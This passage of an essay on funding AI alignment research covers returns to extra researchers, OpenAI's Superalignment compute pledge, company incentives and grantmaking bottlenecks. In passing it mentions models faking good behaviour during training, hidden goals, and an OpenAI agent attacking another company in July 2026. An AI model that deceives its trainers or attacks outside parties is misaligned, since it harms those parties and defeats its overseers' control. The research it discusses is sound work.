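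Progress in alignment would be even harder to measure. Chess programs have ratings, and economists have an imperfect measure of productivity, but alignment researchers have no agreed measure of their progress.

People who model AI progress therefore tend to choose a value. For example, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes 0.75 in its estimates of how much AI could speed up technology. The table shows how much the choice matters.

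| λ | Where the value comes from | Gain in speed from doubling staff | Staff to match an extra year | The same, with six months of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | people add up fully | 100% | 2 times | 3 times |
| 0.75 | assumption in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 68% | 2.5 times | 4.3 times |
| 0.5 | the example above | 41% | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.39 | Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 31% | 6 times | 17 times |
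| 0.2 | Sequeira and Neves, average | 15% | 32 times | 243 times |

The last row shouldn't be taken literally, but money is clearly a poor replacement for a year if λ is anywhere near 0.2.

Two other studies look more directly at research funding and staff, though neither measures λ for a whole field. *Revisiting size effects in higher education research productivity* (2018) found largely constant returns in 106 of the 183 fields it covered at Italian universities, meaning that bigger groups were about as productive per person as smaller ones. But one university can double its staff while the worldwide field barely grows, so the result doesn't show how much work would be duplicated if every group doubled.

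*Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (2016) compared individual researchers and found that papers and citations increased less than proportionally with a researcher's funding. A few exceptionally well-funded people may account for part of this. If the pattern holds in alignment, a donor gets more from funding additional researchers than from giving more money to those already funded, provided the additional researchers are competent.

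Progress also depends on compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies a "parallelization penalty" to labour and research compute together. In that model, doubling the staff without doubling the chips achieves less than λ alone would suggest. For experimental alignment work, it is safer to read N as researchers plus the compute they use, which makes every multiple in the table more expensive.

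The formula also implies that, as long as λ is above 0, enough people can produce any amount of progress, however short the time. The economist Phil Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test several rounds of improvements. Better tools would let more of them work at once, but somebody has to develop those tools first. Trammell writes mainly about AI agents working as researchers, but the limit applies to people too. He adds that this limit has "barely been studied".

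The discussion put yearly spending on AI safety at about $0.1 billion, so the country's $100 billion would have been a thousand times as much. With λ = 0.5, that gives about 32 times the progress, and with λ = 0.2, only 4 times. If there is a ceiling, the field might get even less. Even if the sceptic's prediction is right, much smaller increases could still be well worth making.

### Funding against regulation

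*Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* uses almost the same model to compare money with delay. It multiplies the time available by a term for the number of trained experts and another for how productive their work is, given the AI systems they can study. Its figures imply λ = 0.5. A delay that doubles the time also gives new people a chance to train, so the number of experts might double too, and progress would rise by

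2 × 2^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times.

Doubling the funding alone gives at most 1.4 times the progress. To match the delay, funding has to grow eightfold, since 8^0.5 is also about 2.8. The post takes current spending as $0.2 billion a year, so the target is $1.6 billion. (It treats this as alignment funding, but its starting figure covers all of AI safety.)

On these figures time is far more valuable than money, but the post still recommends asking for money because it is much easier to get. Doubling the time might mean a ten-year delay, which by the post's guess would cost AI companies $5,000 billion in expected value. The extra funding would come to $14 billion over the same ten years. Companies and governments would fight the delay, whereas $1.6 billion is 0.2% of the American military budget. The $100 billion sceptic also thought time was much harder to get than funding.

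The $5,000 billion figure is a very rough guess, and it is for a much longer delay than Amodei wants. The eightfold increase also assumes that money produces trained experts immediately and in proportion to the amount spent. That simplification is tolerable over ten years but not over one, as the example with six months of training showed. Still, the post gives a good reason why a donor who fully accepted Soares's argument might have kept paying for research, because the donor could increase the funding but could not buy the time.

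### Early money and late money

Time and money are therefore partial substitutes, but replacing the same amount of time takes more money as the deadline approaches. Suppose a donor wants the field to make one extra year's progress before some deadline, with λ still at 0.5, training still taking six months, and recruits drawing salaries from the first day.

| Time left when the money arrives | Staff relative to today | Cost, in years of today's payroll |
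| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 1.5 times | 2.5 |
| 2 years | 2.8 times | 3.6 |
| 1 year | 9 times | 8 |
| 6 months or less | impossible | — |

The late donor pays about three times as much as the early one for the same progress, partly because a larger group of researchers duplicates more work and partly because recruits spend more of the remaining time in training. With six months left, a donor can't speed up progress by funding more researchers.

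This assumes that a year of research is equally useful whenever it happens, which Amodei and the $100 billion sceptic both deny. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord used "nearsightedness" to mean that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what work will help. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. If so, early money has no advantage when donors spend it on research into particular systems.

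Ord still saw reasons to start some work early. Work that makes a field grow could plausibly be worth ten times as much when done early, because the people it attracts are available later to take up whatever problems turn out to matter. Research with many successive stages also has to start early, but he was least sure of this consideration. The business examples he knew of suggested a lead of a couple of years at most, far less than Soares's 25. For the following decade, he advised concentrating on growth, training and choosing a direction, and leaving most of the specific research for later. A donor who followed this advice might justify funding little research by pointing to the weakness of the early models, but that would be a poor reason for training few researchers.

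Models differ on how fast donors should spend. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tentatively concluded that donors should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year on reducing AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that donors were spending at most 3%. In the model behind *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate stays at or below 5% even if AGI arrives soon, though the essay acknowledges that the model is wrong. Both models cover more than alignment research.

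Money also affects how long it is worth waiting to launch superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates how long people alive today should want to wait for safer AI, given that many will die of other causes in the meantime. Suppose that launching immediately carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. If safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, the best choice in his basic model is to launch at once, because waiting achieves so little. The best delay is about eight months at 10% a year and 2.6 years at 50%, but only 1.3 years at 90%.

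Extra funding can replace part of a pause, but it can also strengthen the case for one. If it raised the yearly reduction in risk from 10% to 50%, a longer pause would become worthwhile, because researchers would achieve more during it. Faster progress shortens the pause only when progress is already fast. Bostrom leaves future generations out of this calculation, and counting them would probably favour longer delays.

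## What AI companies chose to spend, 2023 to 2024

Frontier AI companies already have the researchers, chips and models that a donor would have to find, so how much alignment research they do depends mostly on how much they want to do. OpenAI made an unusually specific commitment in July 2023, when it promised a fifth of its compute to alignment research.

### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) within four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and they wrote that OpenAI had no way to control it.

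They planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments, and to run it with vast amounts of compute. To make sure they could trust it, they wanted AI systems to help people judge work too hard for people to judge alone. They would also search automatically for bad behaviour and signs of trouble inside the model. They would train misaligned models on purpose and check that their methods caught them, much as Anthropic's auditing experiment did in 2025. They expected to study many of these problems on the models they already had, whereas Amodei says nearly the opposite about the models of 2023.

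The plan needed a lot of compute, and OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as saying that this was "not a small amount". But "to date" made it a fixed amount, and OpenAI's supply of compute was growing. Suppose the company had secured 100 units by July 2023, making the pledge 20 units. If it used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, it would use 1,500 over four years, and the pledge would cover 1.3% of that. Anyone who thought OpenAI had promised a fifth of all the compute it used would have expected 300 units. The growth rate is invented, but any fast growth has a similar effect.

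Even the smaller amount was probably large for the field. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). If OpenAI had secured only $1 billion of compute by that July, the pledge was worth $200 million, or $50 million a year. By comparison, the four funds in McAleese's table gave $115 million to all of AI safety in 2022.

In December 2023 OpenAI added $10 million for outside researchers, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered university labs, nonprofits and individuals $100,000 to $2 million each. Graduate students could apply for $150,000, half of it for compute and other research costs. Applicants did not need experience in alignment.

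Fewer than 2% of applicants for OpenAI's alignment grants succeeded, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024). In 2015, about one in eight applicants won a grant from the Future of Life Institute. Oxford had just won an OpenAI grant, so it had a reason to mention how hard the grants were to get, and OpenAI's invitation to beginners probably attracted many weak proposals. Still, OpenAI had no trouble finding outsiders who wanted to work on alignment.

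### What the team received

In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. He announced his departure from the company in May 2024, and Leike resigned a few days later. Ten months into the four-year project, OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

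When the two leaders left, Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leadership about priorities (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also complained that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, cites about six people who knew the team's work. They said the team got far less than 20% in the regular compute budget, which OpenAI reviews every quarter. Researchers can ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but the sources said senior staff routinely refused the team's requests.

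One source said that nobody had explained how to count the 20% of compute that OpenAI had promised the team. It could have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it dissolved the team. But all the sources agreed that the team never had anything close to 20% of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, though Kahn gives no exact share.

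The compute shortage held back research. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superintelligence, but a source told Kahn that the lack of compute had blocked its more ambitious ideas. The team had capable researchers and access to some of the best models in the world, so it was in effect constrained by funding, though it was short of chips rather than money.

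Five of the sources said that the problem got worse after the fight over Altman, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. If they are right, office politics was partly to blame. Another source said the problem had existed from the start, which is more damaging to OpenAI because Sutskever was still leading the team then.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not answer his questions. But Saunders (2024), a former team member, told the US Senate under his own name that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August. Some kept working on the problem elsewhere, including Leike, who joined Anthropic.

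### How OpenAI answered

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that the company had to keep improving its safety work as its models became more powerful. According to Kahn, they wanted to emphasize testing the models OpenAI was developing much more than theoretical approaches to future ones.

Five senators then asked OpenAI, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, what percentage of its compute it was spending on safety research if not 20%. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise to put 20% toward safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman wrote in a post, reproduced by NDTV, that the commitment was for safety efforts "across the entire company".

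In 2023 OpenAI had promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, and described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on making current models safe and preventing misuse. By 2024 the promise had changed to 20% for safety in general. OpenAI did say in the original announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, so it never promised all of the compute to one team. But under the new wording it could count safety work it would have done anyway toward the 20%.

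One can defend the reorganisation itself, because alignment researchers who work beside the people training a model may find it easier to influence that model, although they lose a separate budget that outsiders can check. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, considered the case for moving the researchers into OpenAI's wider research organisation, but he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

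OpenAI dissolved another team, AGI Readiness, at the end of 2024. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on it, testified in 2026 that the company had become less focused on research and more on products during her time there. She was a witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. The judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

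At the same trial, one of OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that the nonprofit behind the company held a stake worth an estimated $200 billion. He asked an expert witness whether OpenAI had to give up any part of its mission for lack of money. The witness didn't really answer, replying only that it could have had more. The lawyer wanted to show how well the nonprofit had done, but his question also makes it harder to blame a lack of money for any alignment work that OpenAI left undone.

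### Why a company may spend less than society would want

Economists have a standard explanation for cases like this, and it does not require anyone at the company to be careless or dishonest. Suppose $100 million of alignment research would lower the chance of a catastrophe by one in 100,000, and the catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion. The expected benefit is

$100 trillion ÷ 100,000 = $1 billion,

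or ten times the cost. If the company's owners would bear 1% of the loss, their share of the benefit is $10 million. Society would want the research, but the owners would lose $90 million by paying for it.

The company's real cost may also be higher than $100 million, because the experiments take scarce chips away from its products. An executive deciding on a flex request has to weigh a research result that may matter in several years against a product that customers will pay for this quarter. OpenAI would reply that products and investors pay for the chips. Its lawyers raised a version of this argument with Campbell, who agreed that commercial products needed huge amounts of compute but said the mission did not necessarily need it.

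Competition makes the problem worse. Imagine five companies, each with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%.

If one company pays for research that halves its own risk, the total risk falls only to about 38%, because the other four are as dangerous as before. If it publishes the method and all five adopt it, the total falls to about 23%. But the company that paid for the research gains no more safety from it than the four that did not, so each would rather have another company pay.

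Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls the race between AI companies a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side acts in its own interest and all end up worse off. He told Gilson (2026) that a company reasons that it should stay in the race because slowing down would not stop the others and it may be safer than they are. Like Rodriguez's argument about holding models back, this one is about speed and applies only partly to research.

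Saunders told the Senate that the incentive to put speed first affects the whole industry. OpenAI's history fits this, but it is only one company. Its chief scientist had just tried to remove its chief executive, so the refusals might have happened even without competition.

### What customers will pay for

Much alignment work also brings in revenue, which the argument so far has left out. After only its first round of training, a language model continues a piece of text rather than answering a question. Training on human feedback helped turn such models into assistants, and customers would not have paid much for ChatGPT without it. A company that makes its model more obedient, more honest or less offensive can sell more of it and so recover a good part of what the work costs.

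Some alignment research therefore does not need donations, and more money from donors might have replaced money that companies were going to spend anyway. For a chatbot, safety and capabilities often go together, which also helps explain why Altman and Brockman could speak of "harmony of safety and capabilities" without contradicting themselves.

Companies have less commercial reason to fix failures that customers can't see. OpenAI's grants announcement gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. People can't reliably tell whether the code is safe to run, so they can't give useful feedback on it. A customer will complain about a rude answer but may be satisfied with a program that contains a hidden flaw. Aschenbrenner, who worked on the Superalignment team, had warned about this limit of human feedback.

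Companies that follow commercial incentives are likely to leave out methods for supervising AI smarter than its supervisors, tests for a model's hidden goals, and conceptual work like *Corrigibility* that may never improve a product. They also have little reason to check other companies' models. OpenAI created its Superalignment team to do the first two, and the team planned to help align other companies' models. OpenAI closed the team and kept the work on current models, as one would expect if commercial incentives shaped its spending.

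The gap should shrink as models improve. When an agent attacks another company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, its hidden faults become expensive for the developer, and OpenAI paused some of its training that summer. But this gives companies a reason to study failures that already cost them money, and the Superalignment team was trying to prepare for failures nobody had seen yet.

### How much would have been enough?

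*Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, which Science published in the month OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most prominent researchers in machine learning, wrote the paper with colleagues. It estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

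If budgets were divided in the same way, with about 2% going to safety, raising that share to a third would multiply safety spending by about 17. With λ = 0.5 in the earlier formula, that gives roughly four times the progress. A third of each year's budget is also a far bigger commitment than 20% of the compute secured by one date, because it grows with the budget. But the fraction is a judgment, not a calculation, and it covers much more than alignment. A company that counted all its work on human feedback as safety research might get much of the way to a third without starting any new projects.

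Jones tried to calculate an answer for society as a whole. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, models a person who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. If the person spends x, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

The risk is δ₀ without any spending. Money can remove only the share φ of it, and α determines how quickly it does so. Jones sets α from ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent its entire GDP on the problem for one year.

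| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of extinction with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (φ) | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Fraction of that share removed by a year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption | half to one and a half times as much |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |
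| Value placed on future generations | none | none |

With the baseline inputs, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations, optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. For the United States, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, about 2,000 times McAleese's estimate of combined spending by the four funds and the companies' safety teams. Both Jones's and McAleese's figures cover much more than alignment research.

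The result depends heavily on how effective spending is. If a year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best level of spending falls from 15.8% to 7.2% of GDP. At 10%, it falls to zero. It also falls if spending is very effective, to 12.5% of GDP when the share removed is 80%, because society then needs to spend less. Nobody has measured this share, ξ, for AI risk. The simulations treat all values up to 99% as equally likely, but someone who shares Soares's view of serial work would probably choose a very low value for a ten-year deadline. The model also sets no limit on how quickly researchers can put the money to use, and it assumes the first dollars are the most effective.

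The model also seems to contain a mistake, because Jones's March 2025 draft appears to count spending in ten-year periods but the value of a life in single years. The recommended spending, 15.8% of GDP for ten years, costs each person about 1.6 years of income. It lowers the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about 0.6 years of consumption if a life is worth 180 years of consumption. That is less than half the cost. With both in the same units, the best choice in the baseline case is to spend nothing. Gilson was still reporting the 8% average in January 2026.

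A simpler calculation with the same values avoids the problem. Spending 1% of GDP a year for a decade costs about $8,500 per person. If a life is worth $10 million, this is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by at least

$8,500 ÷ $10 million = 0.085 percentage points.

With Jones's baseline inputs, the money lowers the risk by only about 0.033 percentage points, so it isn't worth spending. But he also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the risk is 5% and everything else stays the same, the money lowers it by about 0.17 percentage points and is worth roughly twice its cost, ignoring discounting. Very large spending is still defensible, but only if the risk is higher or the research more effective than in his baseline, or if future generations are given some weight.

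The calculation counts benefits to everyone, so it doesn't give an individual company a reason to pay. Jones raises the possibility of taxing GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and spending the revenue on safety research. Every taxed company would have to pay, so none would lose ground to the others by contributing. Somebody would still have to choose the projects, and if a government chose them, Wentworth's objection to public money would apply.

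## From grant to result: the shortages of 2025

A donor outside the AI companies has to bring researchers, chips and models together one grant at a time. Open Philanthropy, the largest such donor, committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), judged that this had been too slow and wrote that the foundation was "now playing catchup". It had struggled to hire senior people, and a search for an outside expert to run the programme had failed. Its earlier technical grants had also achieved less than it hoped, and he thought it had been slow to notice that better models were making such research more productive.

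That last point partly supports Amodei. Weak models made the largest donor cautious, and they may also have made the early grants disappointing. But Berger was describing a mistake, because by 2024 the models had improved and the foundation's spending hadn't kept up. The foundation probably spent less than the $50 million on alignment, since the same team put about $25 million that year into tests of what AI agents can do, which are safety research only in the wider sense.

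### How a grant becomes research

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy tried to speed up with an open call. Its *Request for Proposals* listed 21 research areas, most of them within alignment research, such as testing whether a model fakes good behaviour during training. The foundation expected to spend about $40 million in five months and had more available if the applications were good enough. The post announcing the call, *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, described it as partly an experiment to gauge demand for such funding.

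Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, which the foundation expected to answer within two weeks. If it was interested, it asked for a research plan, a timeline and a budget. A small grant might need only a short video call, while a larger one needed further discussion. The foundation aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal, and it paid only after legal checks. Projects typically lasted six months to two years.

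If a researcher applied on the closing date, 15 April 2025, heard back in two weeks and took a month to write the full proposal, the decision would have come around the end of July. A project that started immediately would have finished between the end of January 2026 and the summer of 2027. So even when every step goes to plan, a grant takes from nine months to a little over two years to produce a finished project, about as long as the extra time Amodei wants.

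A grantee that has to hire people can't start work at once. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) allowed about three months for its own hiring that winter. Its advert for grantmakers, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, set a deadline of 24 November and gave February as the earliest date for offers. A new research group would probably need about as long to hire.

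Researchers also need models. A grant can pay for API credits, which let them send questions to a company's model and get answers, or for rented chips to run models whose weights are public. But it can't buy a frontier model's secret weights.

Money can also be held up on its way to researchers. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, supports an AI Safety Fund that invited proposals in late 2024. In 2025 the fund gave a little over $5 million to 11 grantees, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, but the organisation that administered the fund wound down the same year.

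| Stage | Time it takes | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open call | about ten weeks for Open Philanthropy's | able researchers don't apply |
| First screening | two weeks | staff can't investigate every promising idea |
| Judging the full proposal | about two months | no grantmaker knows that kind of research |
| Legal checks and payment | varies | the organisation handling the money closes |
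| Hiring | about three months | AI companies pay more |
| Research | six months to two years | researchers lack a supervisor, compute or a model's weights |

### Three grantmakers

Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave away $157 million in 2025, in more than 200 grants. In the organization's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger puts the 2024 total at $46 million and partly credits the open call for the increase. He also writes that by early 2025 the field's main problem had changed from a lack of useful ways to approach the research to a lack of funding and talent.

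The team had only three grantmakers in November 2025. An equal share of the year's total would be about $52 million and 67 grants each, or more than one grant a week. In its advert, the team said it was "regularly bottlenecked" by the grantmakers' time and had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals. It hoped that new staff would let it reopen the call, perhaps permanently. For a researcher whose good proposal nobody has time to investigate, the effect is the same as a shortage of money.

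One of the three, Jake Mendel, had been a researcher. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Mendel (2025) reported that the team and its spending had both roughly tripled in a year, while each dollar achieved about as much as before. Spending per grantmaker therefore stayed at around $50 million, as expected if grantmakers' time set the limit. This isn't a clean test, because the foundation had already decided to spend more and AI models had meanwhile improved. Mendel was also judging his own team's grants, in a post meant to recruit colleagues.

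Mendel's best example shows why the work takes so long. Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 of compute for an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and a colleague, Rajashree Agrawal, $1 million to attempt a much bigger project in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program does what its designer specified. They founded a start-up that later raised money from investors, and they say they would probably not have been so ambitious without the grant. A foundation that only sorted applications might have paid just the $10,000.

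Coefficient Giving's governance team also wanted to spend more time seeking out people to start new projects. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* explains that this takes much more staff time than judging renewals and applications. The team closed its own open call to free up that time, and Coefficient Giving had not decided when to open another.

Hiring more grantmakers was difficult. When Coefficient offered Mendel his job, it told him he was the only candidate left. He thinks most people who could do the job would rather stay in research. Pay is also an obstacle. Berger notes that some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at an AI company, while the highest salary in the advert was about $287,000.

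Luke Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that salary would be less than 1% of the money. If Coefficient paid ten times as much, the salary would still be less than a tenth of the grants. Berger was considering more competitive pay but ruled out matching the companies. The shortage of grantmakers therefore results partly from a decision about salaries, although higher pay would also draw some good researchers away from research.

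### Would faster decisions have helped?

Muehlhauser warned that for each grantmaker Coefficient failed to hire, millions of dollars would usually go unspent for another year. A commenter who had sometimes chosen grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to believe. The commenter could name five organisations that could use an extra $10 million, including MATS and the AI-testing groups METR and Apollo. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to find such organisations. The commenter argued that Coefficient should do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop doing it if it doesn't.

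Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation may still lack money for any of four reasons. It may want other donors so that it doesn't depend on Coefficient, it may have only recently become able to spend more, its extra spending may be useful but fall below Coefficient's bar, or it may be waiting for a grantmaker to review it. His reply weakens his own case a little, because only the organisations waiting for review need another grantmaker.

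Another commenter tried to check the shortage by extrapolating from McAleese's 2025 count of the field, which gave about 1,400 people working on AI safety. There were perhaps 50 full-time grantmakers, or one for every 28 people. That sounds like plenty, especially since many of the 1,400 work at companies or in government and need no grant. A member of Coefficient's staff answered that McAleese's count missed many company staff and academics, and that the relevant group is people who could work on safety if somebody funded them. The commenter objected that this could include almost everyone.

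Somebody else asked why Coefficient didn't simply investigate less. The answer depends on whether money or time is scarcer. Suppose a grantmaker makes 60 careful grants a year and 48 of them turn out well. If she spends half as long on each, she makes 120, and perhaps only 70% turn out well, which is 84. She has funded 36 more good projects, but each good project now costs 14% more money, because she wastes more of it on bad ones:

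(120 ÷ 84) ÷ (60 ÷ 48) ≈ 1.14.

A donor with unspent money should accept funding some bad projects, provided they are merely useless. But some could be harmful, and a commenter cited the 2017 grant to OpenAI as a reason to be careful.

Coefficient later moved in this direction. In 2026 it shortened its investigations and, in one case, took 12 days from the first conversation to approve a $10 million grant to start a new institute, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It still named staff time as its main constraint.

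### Many beginners, few supervisors

MATS, the training programme that had turned away most of its applicants in 2023, began with a $250,000 grant from Open Philanthropy in 2019 and had five fellows in its first cohort. By 2026 it ran several cohorts a year of about 100 people each and accepted between 4% and 7% of applicants. That implies roughly 1,400 to 2,500 applicants per cohort, at least three times the 460 who applied in the summer of 2023, while places per cohort had grown by about two-thirds.

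Money probably wasn't the main obstacle. MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security, a record that should make the programme easy to fund. (Berger, who praises the programme in his letter, discloses that his wife works there.) McAleese's explanation, a lack of mentors, still seems the most likely.

Coefficient had a similar problem with its own staff. Muehlhauser's team had hired several people straight from university or graduate school who soon handled large amounts of money and helped set strategy. But the team could hire only a limited number of such people without more experienced managers.

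People looking for their first job in the field saw this differently. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post complained that organisations keep announcing a shortage of people, encourage anyone in doubt to apply, and then explain that they had too many applicants or too little funding. The commenter suspected that the organisations enjoyed looking selective. A simpler explanation is that a research group can be short of people able to lead a project while turning away hundreds who would need somebody to lead them. That doesn't justify inviting applications from people the group does not intend to consider.

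Coefficient's advert asked for between six months and two years of experience in technical safety, even for the most junior post. If donors cut back on training beginners after the 2023 funding shortage, as Wentworth's argument implied they should, people with that experience would have been scarcer by 2025.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks, took on several of these shortages at once. On 30 July 2025 it launched a fund of over £15 million for alignment research (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). The fund's first backers included the Canadian government's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the foundation Schmidt Sciences. The institute's call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, was open to everyone from alignment experts to people "just beginning to explore" the field.

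Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The Alignment Project also offered compute and API credits for experiments that a university could not normally afford. The institute's alignment researchers could help applicants shape their projects and discuss problems with them later, and private investors might support commercial ideas. Few academic grants come with this much help, and the help was probably useful to people new to the field.

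The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the ability of the team, and invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals. Its staff helped them improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board chose the winners. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* names three winning projects to show the range.

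One project belongs to LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded. It is building a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to behave as little like an agent as possible, to reduce the risk of deception or hidden goals. In another project, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying which rules and incentives would keep AI systems under control. They are also studying what designers could achieve by deliberately making a system forget things, which an employer cannot do with a human worker.

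At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Current optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The new optimiser behaves according to a known probability distribution, so the researchers hope to predict the outcome and steer training away from misaligned solutions.

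All three projects bring able people to alignment, and the economists at least might not have worked on it otherwise. But the Stanford project continues work on an optimiser that Silverstein had already helped develop, and it will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. That work could help capabilities as much as alignment. Someone who shares Wentworth's doubts about public money might see the project as existing work under a new label. Still, a method for predicting what training will produce would be valuable even if its inventors first wanted it for something else.

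The British government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, nearly seven months after the launch. Its announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, reported 60 projects in eight countries and a fund that had grown to £27 million. OpenAI had contributed £5.6 million ($7.5 million), about a fifth of the total and less than the $10 million it had announced for outside alignment researchers in 2023.

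The institute planned a second round for the summer of 2026, but later said on its website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. According to the website, the first round awarded more than £27 million. If so, that round used up everything the partners had given, which would explain the change of plan, though a lack of staff could also explain it.

### Too little money, or too few good proposals?

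The Alignment Project funded fewer than 8% of its applications. That percentage alone is poor evidence of a shortage of money, because it depends on how many weak applications a call attracts. The institute's call invited complete newcomers, and relevance was one of the first-stage tests, so some of the 800 applications were probably not about alignment.

Other programmes had similar rates. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports over 300 applications for 20 grants to protect society from AI risks, a wider field than alignment. Scott Alexander's grants programme, which supports good causes of all kinds, funded 42 of 654 applications. He explains in *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) that he turned down many great ideas, sometimes because his team could not investigate them deeply enough and sometimes because there wasn't enough money. He adds that a few of the other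 applicants had delusions brought on by chatbots. A low acceptance rate can therefore reflect shortages of money, expert judgment and good proposals at the same time.

If £27 million paid for 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000, and the original £15 million would have paid for about 33. The other 27 needed money from the partners who joined later. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, OpenAI said its contribution would not influence the choice of projects and would only increase the number of vetted teams that the fund could support. So until the new partners joined, there was probably too little money for all the projects that had passed expert review.

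The size of the remaining shortage depends on how many of the rejected applications deserved funding. The institute turned down about 700 before the shortlist and 41 of the 101 on it. All 41 may have deserved funding, along with some of the 700.

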